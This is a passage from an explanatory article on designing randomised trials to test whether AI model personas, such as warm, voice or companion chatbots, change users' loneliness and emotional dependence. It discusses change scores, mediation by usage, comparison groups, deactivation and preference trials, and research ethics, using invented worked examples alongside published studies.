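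Now suppose the heavy users were going through a bad patch, and half of the 0.50 would have disappeared anyway. Their loneliness falls by 0.25 more than that of light users, so the change scores make heavy use look like a remedy. If scores are free of noise and everyone's loneliness moves back towards the average at the same rate, adjusting for the starting score correctly gives an effect of zero. Statisticians call this conflict Lord's paradox, after Frederic Lord, who described it in 1967. The data alone can't show which assumption holds. Neither method helps with the break-ups in the earlier example, because everyone there started at 2.0, and subtracting 2.0 from every score leaves the differences between people unchanged.

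Adjusting for the starting score and using change scores both give unbiased comparisons between randomly assigned personas, because the groups start out equal on average. Adjusting for the starting score is slightly more efficient. With change scores, detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations would take about 630 people per group, rather than the 570 given earlier.

Dependence is an exception because it was first measured after a week of use. In the earlier example of a voice that raised dependence, adjustment recovered about half of the true effect, while a change score would recover only a third.

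### Controls, small effects and short conversations

Ophir and colleagues also object that the March models compared personal and impersonal conversations with open-ended ones, in which people could discuss either kind of topic. They argue that impersonal conversation would have been a cleaner placebo. That is true for measuring what personal conversation adds, but the choice of reference group doesn't alter the fitted model. It only determines which differences appear in the table, and anyone can calculate the missing one by subtraction, though its standard error takes more work. For a developer, the open-ended condition is also the closest to the actual product.

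The critique's argument about effect size is stronger. The largest interaction between topic and usage was 0.05, which Ophir and colleagues equate to a correlation of about 0.05. They doubt that effects this small matter in practice, but such effects can matter in a widely used product. The better reason for caution is that very little bias is enough to produce such a small estimate.

They also find it implausible that about five minutes a day could make people lonelier or emotionally dependent. This argument is reasonable for loneliness but weaker for dependence. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to an assistant for only 5 to 10 minutes each weekday, and warm assistants still produced more separation distress than cold ones.

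Ophir and colleagues conclude that participants were less lonely on average after the study, especially those with the engaging voice. That conclusion has the same weaknesses as the one they reject. The average fall could be seasonal, and the engaging voice's advantage came from models that adjusted for minutes of use, the variable whose interpretation they dispute. They do add that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety, and that vulnerable people may respond differently.

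### When extra use is how the harm happens

Adjusting for usage would be a mistake even if usage were unrelated to vulnerability, because it hides any harm that a persona does by keeping people talking. People given the engaging voice used the assistant for 1.81 minutes a day longer than people given text. Suppose each extra daily minute raised loneliness by 0.02 points and the voice had no other effect. Giving people the voice would then make them 0.036 points lonelier. If the developer compared people at equal minutes, they would find no difference and wrongly conclude that the voice was harmless.

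Researchers who want to know how much of an effect runs through usage can attempt a mediation analysis. It extends potential outcomes to two variables. Let Y(voice, 10) be a person's loneliness after using the voice for 10 minutes a day, and let M(text) and M(voice) be the minutes that person would choose with each assistant. The total effect then splits into two parts:

direct effect = E[Y(voice, M(text))] − E[Y(text, M(text))]

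effect through usage = E[Y(voice, M(voice))] − E[Y(voice, M(text))]

Both contain Y(voice, M(text)), the loneliness of someone who has the voice but uses it for exactly as long as they would have used text. Researchers can't observe this in an ordinary trial, so they have to infer it from other people. To do so, they must have measured everything that affects both minutes and loneliness, including break-ups, new jobs and a wish for company, and the persona must not have changed any of these common causes. Attachment could easily violate the second assumption, since an engaging voice might make people fonder of the assistant, and that fondness might both lengthen their conversations and make other company less appealing. Randomly assigning the persona doesn't ensure that either assumption holds.

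Duration is also hard to compare between voice and text, since ten minutes of speech may contain much less conversation than ten minutes of text. Counting messages doesn't solve this, because people may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time aloud. Fang and colleagues chose duration for that reason.

### Randomising time as well as persona

A better way to learn about usage is to assign it. Ophir and colleagues recommend experiments that manipulate duration, and studies outside AI have already done this. Kaveladze et al. (2025) randomised the length of brief psychological exercises in *Longer Single-Session Interventions May Not Be Better*. In one trial, they expected a 23-minute exercise to reduce loneliness over eight weeks more than an 8-minute version, but the paper concludes that longer exercises may not be better. *Limiting social media to one hour a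 day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found this effect in young adults with symptoms of depression and anxiety. Both studies set the amount of time instead of only recording it, though neither result transfers directly to chatbots.

A natural extension for a persona trial is to assign everyone an assistant, give some people a time allowance, and let the rest use the assistant as much as they like. In this invented example, voice has no effect of its own on loneliness, each extra minute of use a day raises loneliness by 0.004 points, and everyone with an allowance uses exactly that much. People without an allowance average 7.5 minutes a day with text and 17.5 with voice.

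| Mean loneliness | 5 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day | Free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.15 | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Voice | 2.15 | 2.21 | 2.20 |
| Effect of voice | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.04 |

The columns with fixed time show what the voice does at equal use, without the bias that comes from comparing people who chose the same number of minutes. The free-use column shows the effect of releasing the voice. Comparing results along a row shows the effect of time. A developer with these results could keep the voice and limit or discourage long sessions, an option that a trial of persona alone would not have revealed.

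Participants will not use exactly the time they are given. Someone allowed 20 minutes may stop after three, and someone who reaches a five-minute limit may open a competitor's chatbot. Researchers should therefore compare people by the allowance they were assigned, because sorting them by the minutes they actually used would bring the original problem back. This measures the effect of the allowance, which will usually be smaller than the effect of the minutes themselves. The design also needs a large sample. Detecting the 0.04 points in the free-use column would take about 2,260 people per assistant, even with adjustment for starting scores, plus more for the groups with fixed allowances.

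## Choosing the comparison group and the people studied

Most of the trials described so far compared one assistant with another. Researchers can also compare an assistant with a game, a diary, another person or nothing, and this choice can determine whether the assistant appears to help.

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked online workers to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot companion called Jessie, talking to another participant, using YouTube, or sitting alone with their thoughts. Before and after, people rated how lonely they felt at that moment on a 100-point scale. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points among those who talked to Jessie. The table shows the difference between this change and the change in each of the other groups, with approximate intervals calculated from the reported statistics.

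| Jessie compared with | Difference in change in loneliness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting alone | −11.7 | −16.5 to −6.9 |
| YouTube | −3.7 | −8.4 to 1.0 |
| Another person | +0.4 | −6.2 to 6.9 |

Jessie, the AI companion, did much better than solitude, partly because 15 minutes of solitude made people 4.9 points lonelier. The paper concludes that Jessie also did better than YouTube and as well as a person, but these groups had only 37 to 54 people each. The loneliness results are consistent with Jessie being no better than YouTube, and with it being anywhere from 6 points better to 7 points worse than a person.

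In medical research, a treatment's measured benefit can depend on the comparison group. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, a meta-analysis, puts the benefit of group therapy at 0.89 standard deviations against a waiting list or minimal attention, but finds none against more active comparison groups. Disagreement over which comparison group to use led the US National Institutes of Health to convene an expert panel, according to the *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health*. *Efficacy of an Unguided, Digital Single-Session Intervention for Internalizing Symptoms*, a trial that used the panel's framework, explains that no single comparison group is best and that the trial's main aim should guide the choice. For example, a developer choosing between two personas needs to compare those personas, while a university deciding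 whether to pay for chatbots or a peer programme needs to compare chatbots with peers.

### Effects of AI and effects of its persona

A warm assistant's effect compared with no AI has two parts:

Y(warm) − Y(no AI) = [Y(warm) − Y(plain)] + [Y(plain) − Y(no AI)]

Only the difference between the warm and plain personas is an effect of warmth. In the invented population from the first section, mean loneliness was 2.18 with the warm persona and 2.15 with the plain one. Suppose it would be 2.07 with no AI. A trial comparing the warm assistant with no AI would then find that the assistant raised mean loneliness by 0.11. Making the assistant plain would remove 0.03 of that increase and leave 0.08.

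De Freitas and colleagues measured both parts in another experiment, with about 1,400 people. Jessie lowered momentary loneliness by 8.7 points, and an unemotional general assistant lowered it by 2.1. Loneliness rose by 0.5 points with a bot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. The 6.6-point gap between Jessie and the general assistant was most of the 9.2-point gap between Jessie and the limited bot, so the persona mattered a good deal, at least for how people felt minutes later. But the general assistant had no name, labelled each message as AI-generated and had instructions to be formal and avoid personal interaction. Most commercial assistants are friendlier than that, so making one a little plainer would probably change less.

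### Fourteen days without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages, including from other devices.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028, which implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19). That group also reported more social support and more in-person contact. The groups did not differ significantly in mood, broader wellbeing or working hours. Among the 442 people who answered again two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16.

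This is evidence about using AI, and we can learn little about personas from it. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversation topics were relationships and personal reflection. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues once they could no longer ask a chatbot. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing exchanges like these, a plain assistant would increase loneliness about as much as a warm one.

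Daily time spent with AI made no difference to the result, which counts against the idea that AI simply takes up hours people would have spent with friends. However, participants estimated their own time, and poor estimates can hide a real relationship. People with older accounts benefited more. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become more embedded in their routines. That is possible, but nobody randomised account age, and early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs or how many people they can turn to for help.

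Participants also knew which group they were in. Someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected, and may make an effort to see friends. Having the comparison group abstain for a day was meant to reduce this problem, but abstaining for one day is much easier. Participants were paid $80 to abstain for two weeks and $5.71 to abstain for a day. Mood did not improve, which suggests that the larger payment didn't make people feel better in general, but participants could still have had expectations specifically about their social lives. A stricter trial would pay the comparison group the same amount to give up something equally inconvenient, such as streaming video.

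Dropout was also uneven, with about 14% of the 14-day group missing the final survey, against 26% of the one-day group. If the people missing from the one-day group would have finished 0.39 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, and the 14-day group's dropouts resembled its stayers, that alone would produce a difference of 0.10 standard deviations between the groups in the final survey. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for dropout, which is reassuring, but only for the characteristics they measured.

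Finally, everyone in the trial had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This excluded people who would have wanted more money, perhaps because they needed AI for work or found evenings too hard without it. The most dependent users are probably over-represented among those excluded, and giving up AI could have helped them more than other people or made them miserable.

### A game, a diary and a fellow student

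*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* compared chatting with an activity that was similar in most respects but didn't provide company. It assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either using Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing *New York Times* word games. Both groups typed alone on a device, answered the same surveys and spoke to the same interviewer, so the comparison removes any effect of the routine or of the researchers' attention.

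Loneliness and social health did not differ between the groups. But 78 and 77 people finished, so the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.45 standard deviations, more than four times the effect of deactivation. Word games may not be neutral either, since players can compare scores with friends. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* warns that a comparison activity credible enough to satisfy participants may itself contain active ingredients.

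The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but not at the end of the trial. Four weeks later, 62% of the word-game players who replied said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. This counts against the idea that everyone who tries a companion app gets hooked, but it is weaker evidence about people who would have downloaded one themselves.

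Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) added a human alternative in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Every day for two weeks, 296 first-semester university students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only those who texted a student were less lonely afterwards. Sam reduced negative mood more than journaling did, but did not reduce loneliness any more.

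A lack of warmth does not explain why Sam failed. The researchers built it to listen, validate feelings and check in, and it scored as more empathetic than the students' human partners in their analysis of the messages. Students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li's team suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it, although the trial did not test this separately.

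The human partners also had advantages unrelated to texting. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they met briefly in person before texting. They attended the same university, and about a third exchanged contact details. De Freitas (2026) raises the in-person meeting as an objection in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, and adds that it was unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that it did remember them (*Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*). When the chat rooms stayed open for another week, 33% of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers.

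### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from when researchers asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues mostly asked minutes after a chat, while Li and colleagues asked at the end of two weeks. Li told 404 Media that people do report feeling better when asked right after the interaction.

A week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues suggests the same. Each day, 314 people talked to Jessie and 362 only reported their loneliness. The Jessie group scored 5.9 points lower after chatting than before. It also scored about 5.5 points lower than the comparison group, but that result compares readings taken just after a chat with readings that followed no activity. A lasting benefit should still be visible before the next day's chat, and there was little sign of one. The Jessie group averaged 36.6 before chatting, while the comparison group averaged 37.1, 35.0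 and 33.1 on days two, three and five. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, so without the comparison group the researchers might have credited Jessie with the whole decline. The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), now describes the benefit as "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

The human comparisons differed too. A stranger met online for 15 minutes offers little beyond the conversation, whereas a fellow student might become a friend. Jessie could therefore match the stranger and Sam could fall short of the student even if the two chatbots were equally good.

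The deactivation result is also compatible with the null result for Replika, because Zhao and colleagues removed every assistant from people whose daily routines depended on them, while the Replika trial added 10 minutes of chatting to people's existing routines. The Replika trial was also too small to rule out an effect of 0.10 standard deviations. Together, the experiments suggest that a caring chatbot briefly eases loneliness, that two or three weeks of daily chats affect it about as much as a game or a diary does, and that heavy reliance on AI for everyday tasks may slightly reduce contact with people.

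### Whom a trial speaks for

A trial's average effect applies to people like its participants. If 10% of participants are very lonely, and a persona makes them 0.30 points lonelier but doesn't affect anyone else, the average increase in loneliness will be 0.03 points. On a companion app where half the users are very lonely, the same persona would cause an average increase of 0.15 points. Researchers can reweight a trial's results this way for a different population if lonely volunteers respond as lonely app users do.

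App reviews suggest that loneliness is much more common among some apps' users than others'. De Freitas and colleagues trained a language model to detect mentions of loneliness and found them in 19.5% of Replika's App Store reviews but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Reviewers aren't typical users, and people may mention loneliness because an app is marketed as a cure for it. Still, a developer should hesitate before applying a result from ChatGPT users to a companion app.

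Participants' prior experience with AI also affects what a trial measures. Giving people a new assistant shows its effect on new users, for whom the novelty may wear off and attachment may not yet have formed. A deactivation trial measures the effect on established users, who may have lost the habit of asking other people for help, so the two effects need not be equal and opposite. A sample of established users also leaves out people who disliked AI and gave it up, so it will tend to contain people whom AI suited.

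Few trials deliberately recruit lonely people. Of the 25 randomised trials of loneliness programmes in *Loneliness as a Public Health Challenge*, only three required a minimum loneliness score. Most students in Li's trial were not very lonely at the start, so it provides little evidence about severe isolation. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, thinks AI companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults.

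In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) enrolled 73 adults over 65 who lived alone near Tokyo and scored above a loneliness threshold, which shows that such people can be recruited. Half received a talking robot for four weeks, and their loneliness fell by 3.1 points more than that of the other half (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9, on a scale from 20 to 80). However, human operators wrote the robot's replies and relatives could send messages through it, so the trial tested a new channel for human contact more than an AI persona. The comparison group received nothing during the trial, and participants knew whether they had a robot.

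Nearly all of this evidence lacks data on minors. The trials in this section enrolled adults or university students. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. He argues that adolescents may be especially vulnerable because their social sensitivity develops before their impulse control. If so, reassuring results from adults might not apply to adolescents.

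### Do lonelier people respond differently?

If researchers can't run a separate trial of vulnerable users, they can look for differences within a general one. The Replika trial divided its chatbot users into a more vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on first-day measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they thought the chatbot had affected their relationships.

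That result is weaker than it sounds. With groups of this size, the smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.65 standard deviations. The measure also recorded the size of the reported effect but not its direction, so the two groups could have had identical scores even if the chatbot had greatly helped the less vulnerable group and greatly harmed the other.

Another common mistake is to look only at who improved. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a summary of a research talk at the Thai business school Sasin, reports that lonelier people benefit more. Regression to the mean can produce the same pattern. The loneliest people in any sample tend to become less lonely even without treatment, because some of them joined during an unusually bad week or scored high by chance. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.8 and have the same spread, someone who starts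 one point above average will typically finish only 0.8 points above it.

The invented trial below shows how this can turn a harm into an apparent benefit.

| Starting loneliness | Change with warm persona | Change with plain persona | Effect of warm persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point above average | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| 1 point below average | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.01 |

Lonely people improved with the warm persona but would have improved more with the plain one. A researcher who looked only at the warm column would miss this and conclude that the warm persona helps them. The evidence that lonely people respond differently is the interaction between persona and starting loneliness, which is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

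In *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention*, Murayama and Takase (2026) found that lonelier participants had improved by 2.5 points more than the others once both groups had used the robot. They acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain part of this difference, and that they cannot attribute the association to the robot because the analysis did not compare periods with and without it. They present their findings as hypotheses for later trials because they had 67 participants and did not correct for testing many characteristics.

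Testing whether a persona affects lonely people differently from everyone else takes many participants, especially when the lonely group is small. If lonely people make up a tenth of the sample, detecting a difference between the two groups' effects takes about 11 times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. Recruiting lonely people until they make up half the sample reduces this to four times as many. Researchers should also choose the subgroup before they see the results and define it from answers given before random assignment. Analysing loneliness as a continuous score is better than splitting people at the median, which treats someone just above the median as if they were among the loneliest.

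### Randomising people at risk

Recruiting lonely or dependent users means experimenting on the people whom a persona is most likely to hurt. The best-known warning is Facebook's emotional contagion study, published in 2014, in which researchers reduced the amount of positive or negative content in users' News Feeds and tracked what those users then posted. According to *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet*, people who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive and more negative ones, and the reverse happened when they saw fewer negative posts. It is doubtful that the users gave informed consent or could opt out. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes the public outcry that followed, though some scholars defended the experiment and called for more like it.

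A developer that varied an assistant's warmth without telling users, to see who became lonelier, would be repeating that design with a more intimate product. Releasing the warm version to everyone without a trial may expose more people to harm, and the developer would learn less. That is a good reason to run the trial, but the developer still needs participants' consent first.

What participants are told when they consent can affect the results, because people who know that a trial is about dependence may watch for it in themselves. Researchers can describe the kinds of assistant participants might get, the risks and the right to leave without revealing which version they expect to do worse. With an ethics board's approval, De Freitas and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot Jessie was a person, then explained the deception at the end. Such deception is easier to defend in a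 15-minute chat than in a month-long relationship with someone who is grieving. For minors, researchers would normally need both a parent's permission and the young person's agreement.

Excluding everyone with a history of mental illness would make a trial safer but less informative. *Efficacy of an Unguided, Digital Single-Session Intervention for Internalizing Symptoms* instead enrolled paid online workers with current or past mental health problems. A persona trial could also enroll such people while excluding those in immediate crisis, and could limit the risk by assigning only versions that are no more intense than the assistant participants already use. Taking a companion away could also be risky, since Replika users in research that De Freitas describes expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology.

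The trial needs short, regular questionnaires, automated detection of crisis messages, and trained staff who monitor these for warning signs and can contact participants and direct them to help. If staff move a participant to a different assistant for safety, the researchers should still count that person in their original group (an intention-to-treat comparison), because leaving out those who got worse would hide the harm.

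Researchers also need a rule for stopping the whole trial, agreed in advance and preferably applied by a committee independent of the developer. Checking the results twice at the 5% level raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 8%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. For example, a trial with 1,770 people per group might find halfway through that 125 of 885 people with the warm persona have had a serious decline in wellbeing, against 88 of 885 with the plain one (p = 0.007). The Pocock rule sets the same threshold of 0.029 for both checks, so the committee would stop the trial. The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires a p-value of about 0.005 at the first check and is more lenient at the second, so the committee would continue. For vulnerable users, the Pocock rule is the better choice for detecting harm, because stopping a harmless persona's trial early does less damage than leaving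 people with a harmful one.

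## Trials that randomise whether users may choose

A trial that assigns every participant a persona estimates the average effect among them. It can't show how the persona affects the people who would have chosen it, because no participant chooses a persona. In a preference trial, researchers first randomly assign users to a choice group or an assigned group. People in the choice group pick their own persona, and researchers randomly give each person in the assigned group the warm persona or the plain one. The two groups are alike on average at the start, and the trial provides a self-selected comparison in the first and a randomised comparison in the second.

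### Finding the missing score

In the first section's invented population, a preference trial large enough for chance not to matter would give these results.

| Group | Mean loneliness |
|---|---|
| Choice group, picked warm (30%) | 2.60 |
| Choice group, picked plain (70%) | 2.00 |
| Assigned warm | 2.18 |
| Assigned plain | 2.15 |

Because the first draw was random, about 30% of the people assigned the plain persona would have picked the warm one, although nobody knows which people they are. Call their mean score x. The other 70% have the persona they wanted, so they should score 2.00, like the people who picked plain in the choice group. The mean of everyone assigned the plain persona is then

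2.15 = 0.3x + 0.7 × 2.00

which gives

x = (2.15 − 0.7 × 2.00) / 0.3 = 2.50

The developer's survey lacks this number. The effect on choosers is 2.60 − 2.50 = 0.10, and the selection difference is 2.50 − 2.00 = 0.50. We can repeat the steps for the people assigned the warm persona. Those who prefer the plain persona would then score (2.18 − 0.3 × 2.60) / 0.7 = 2.00 with the warm one, the same as with the plain one, so warmth would not affect them.

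There is a shorter route to the effect on choosers. If p is the share of the choice group that picks warm, then

effect on choosers = (mean of the whole choice group − mean of those assigned plain) / p

The whole choice group averages 0.3 × 2.60 + 0.7 × 2.00 = 2.18, which is 0.03 higher than the 2.15 average in the group assigned the plain persona. People who prefer plain have the plain persona in both groups, so the difference comes entirely from the 30% who prefer warm, and the warm persona's effect on them is 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.10. *What Can We Learn From A Doubly Randomized Preference Trial?* points out that the design separately identifies the average effect, the effect on people who would take the treatment and the effect on people who would not. One trial can therefore inform all three of the developer's decisions from the first section.

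### From clinics to television

The statistician Gerta Rücker proposed the two-stage design for medical trials in 1989. *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials* (Walter, Turner and colleagues, 2017) builds on her model, which uses slightly different definitions. In this model, the selection effect is the gap between the two kinds of people, averaged over both treatments, which is 0.55 in the invented population. The preference effect is half the difference between the treatment's effects on the two kinds of people, or 0.05. *Causal Inference in Hybrid Intervention Trials Involving Treatment Choice* (Long, Little and Lin, 2008) restates the problem in terms of potential outcomes and applies this approach to a trial of programmes for women with heart disease.

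Political scientists had a similar problem with partisan television. If an experiment makes everyone watch a partisan programme, the average effect includes many people who would never have chosen it. *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials* (Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that asked 3,023 American adults which of four programmes they would like to watch. After some unrelated questions, a random half could choose a programme and the rest were assigned one. People who would have chosen entertainment rated partisan news from the opposing side less favourably than entertainment. Among people who would have chosen the opposing side's news, the results were compatible with no difference.

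In 1989, Brewin and Bradley described a medical trial design that gives patients the treatment they prefer and randomises only those who have no preference. Fewer patients object to this design, but it shows the treatment's effect only on people without a preference. A developer worried about users who seek out warmth would learn nothing reliable about them.

### If choosing has an effect of its own

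The calculation assumes that a persona affects people equally whether they choose it or are assigned it. Suppose instead that being allowed to choose makes everyone in the choice group 0.02 points less lonely, whichever persona they pick. That group's mean falls to 2.16, and the estimated effect on choosers becomes (2.16 − 2.15) / 0.3, or about 0.03. Because the formula divides by p, an error of 0.02 in the group's mean becomes an error of about 0.07 in the estimate.

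Some evidence suggests that choice matters. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), an experiment with 162 people, found that generating an avatar for a companion chatbot increased rapport with it. The avatar condition explained about 4% of the variation in rapport. Generating an avatar takes more effort than picking "warm" from a menu, so an ordinary choice of persona may have a smaller effect.

The medical evidence is harder to interpret. *Patients’ preferences within randomised trials*, which pooled data from individual patients, found that about 57% had a preference. Those randomised to their preferred treatment did 0.162 standard deviations better than patients who were indifferent. That difference is larger than most of the persona effects a developer would be looking for. It could be a real effect rather than a bias, since a treatment may work better in people who want it, and preference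 trials are meant to detect that. Patients with a preference may also differ from indifferent patients in other ways.

### If preferences change

The 30% who prefer warmth are those who would pick it on the day they are asked. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that such preferences can shift within minutes. After a five-minute conversation about an emotional experience, 70.1% of people assigned to talk to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human stranger. The paper also reports new results from the 28-day MIT and OpenAI trial, in which the share of participants who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share rose by 11.6 percentage points among those assigned personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned impersonal ones.

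Researchers should therefore record each person's choice before anyone has used either persona, and keep classifying people by that choice even if they later change their minds. To study people who settle on the warm persona after trying both for a month, a developer needs a different trial, in which everyone tries both before the first randomisation.

### If assigned users resent their persona

People who wanted one treatment and received another may feel cheated. *The effect of patients’ preference on outcome*, a study of wart treatments, calls this risk "resentful demoralisation" and notes that such patients may also be more likely to drop out. Suppose that, in the invented population, resentment makes people who wanted warmth but were assigned the plain persona 0.10 points lonelier. They score 2.60 instead of 2.50, and the mean for everyone assigned the plain persona rises to 2.18. The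 choice group also averages 2.18, so the trial would show no effect on choosers, and the resentment would hide the harm from warmth.

Whether it is an error to count participants' disappointment depends on the decision the trial is meant to inform. A company that withdraws a warm persona will also disappoint the people who liked it, so their disappointment is part of the effect of withdrawing the persona, but not of never having offered it.

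Some users assigned a persona they didn't want will get the one they wanted anyway. If a fifth of those who wanted warmth persuade their plain assistant to be warm, the estimated effect on choosers falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Other users will drop out of the trial. Chen and Wang (2023), in *A scoping review on two-stage randomized preference trial*, pooled six trials in mental health and addiction and found that 18.3% of people in the choice groups dropped out, compared with 28.7% in the assigned groups. In a trial of treatments for heavy menstrual bleeding that Walter and colleagues reanalyse, 41 women in the assigned group refused to take part after enrolling, compared with 5 in the choice group. William Shadish and colleagues concluded that the design works well in theory but suffers in practice from dropout and incomplete treatment.

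Unequal dropout is especially damaging here because the estimator compares the choice group directly with an assigned group. If dropout shifts either group's mean by 0.01, the estimated effect on choosers moves by 0.03. Researchers can reduce the problem by paying people to complete questionnaires even if they have stopped using the assistant.

### When few people choose the feature

Random error also grows when p is small, because most of the choice group then provides no information about warmth. The table shows how many people are needed in each group, the choice group and the group assigned plain, for 80% power. These numbers assume that the warm persona makes its choosers 0.10 points lonelier and that loneliness has a standard deviation of 0.77, as in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

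| Share who pick warm | Difference between the two groups' means | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 3,720 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 10,300 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 93,100 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 372,000 |

Halving the share of users who choose a feature quadruples the number of people each group needs. If only 0.1% of users chose it, as with GPT-4o before its retirement, each group would need about 930 million people. The usual adjustment for starting scores would cut every figure by 64%, but that would still leave about 335 million people per group in this case.

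The estimate of a preference effect can be imprecise when too few participants express a preference, as in the trial of treatments for menstrual bleeding. Of 130 women in the choice group, 19 chose medication, 21 chose surgery and 90 had no preference. The assigned group showed a clear benefit of surgery, 12.1 points on a bleeding score with a standard error of 1.5. The preference effect was 0.9 points with a standard error of 6.6, so it could have been as large as the benefit of surgery, in either direction.

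Walter and colleagues suspect that so many women were undecided partly because the information sheet invited them to say if they felt "strongly" about a treatment. They recommend keeping undecided people in the analysis as a third group. Researchers can randomise the undecided people in the choice group between the treatments to see how they score with each, and then subtract their contribution from the assigned groups' means as well. Dropping them would bias the results, because the assigned groups also contain undecided people.

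An assistant's settings menu raises the same issue, because many users will never open it. Requiring everyone in the choice group to pick a persona would lead some to pick carelessly. If the real product will have a plain default, it makes more sense to give the choice group that default and count people who keep it as having picked plain. The result then applies to people who would bother to switch to warm.

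### Asking everyone before assignment

In a cheaper variant, researchers ask all participants which persona they would prefer, then assign one at random. They compare the warm and plain personas separately among people who said they wanted the warm one. Some of these people use the plain persona, so researchers can observe the result instead of inferring the missing 2.50.

This removes most of the random error. To detect the same effect of 0.10 points, researchers need about 930 people who want warmth in each assigned group. If 30% of users want warmth, researchers would have to enrol 3,100 people per group instead of 10,300. If 10% want it, they would have to enrol 9,300 instead of 93,100. They could enrol fewer people by recruiting mainly those who say they want warmth.

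The saving depends on people's answers matching what they would choose. In the media experiment by Knox and colleagues, 87% of people who were free to choose picked the kind of programme they had named earlier in the same survey. If one in ten people in the invented population named the wrong persona, regardless of which they preferred, the estimated effect on choosers would be 0.08 instead of 0.10. The error could be larger if wrong answers were related to loneliness, for instance if lonely people were embarrassed to admit wanting a warm assistant. In the media experiment, people who had said they preferred entertainment but then chose news from their own side rated it 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 among people who had wanted that news from the start.

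Participants also have little reason to state their preferences carefully if their answers don't affect assignment. *Incorporating Preferences Into Treatment Assignment Problems* (2023) notes that any answer is then as good as any other. Asking people what they want just before refusing it may also provoke the resentment that researchers hope to avoid. In the two-stage design, researchers don't have to ask the assigned group what they prefer.

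Knox and colleagues combine the two approaches by asking everyone what they prefer and then letting a random half choose. This lets researchers check whether choosing matters. If it has no effect, and stated preferences are accurate, people who choose a persona should score the same as people who asked for it and were assigned it at random. In the media experiment, viewers who had asked for news from their own side gave it an average rating of 0.67, whether they chose it or were assigned it. For entertainment, the average was 0.68 among choosers and 0.64 among assigned viewers. This gap may arise because choosers could pick between a cooking programme and one about unpleasant jobs, while assigned viewers got one of the two at random. A persona trial would have the same problem if choosers could pick from several warm voices and assigned users got one at random.

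The combined design is also useful for comparing three or more personas. With three, the people assigned the plain persona include two groups who would have chosen something else, and researchers can't work out both groups' scores from one mean. They then have to trust the stated preferences or accept a range of possible effects. Knox and colleagues compared watching the opposing side's news with watching entertainment. Among people who said they wanted the opposing side's news, an estimate that assumed stated preferences were accurate suggested that watching it lowered their opinion of the media. Without that assumption, the range of possible effects centred on zero.

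### The nearest studies of AI

As of November 2026, no published trial of an AI persona appears to have used either variant. Two-stage trials are rare even in mental health, where Chen and Wang found only six after screening 1,974 records. In persona research, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned assistants in one study and let people choose in another, but did not combine the two in a single trial. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* recorded which style of chatbot people wanted only after they had used the assigned styles, which could have changed their preferences.

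The closest study, by Shi and colleagues, compares an AI with a human. In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Most preferred the AI (69.6% in the first experiment and 63.2% in the second). The researchers then assigned each participant a partner at random, told them which kind they had, and let them exchange messages for five minutes.

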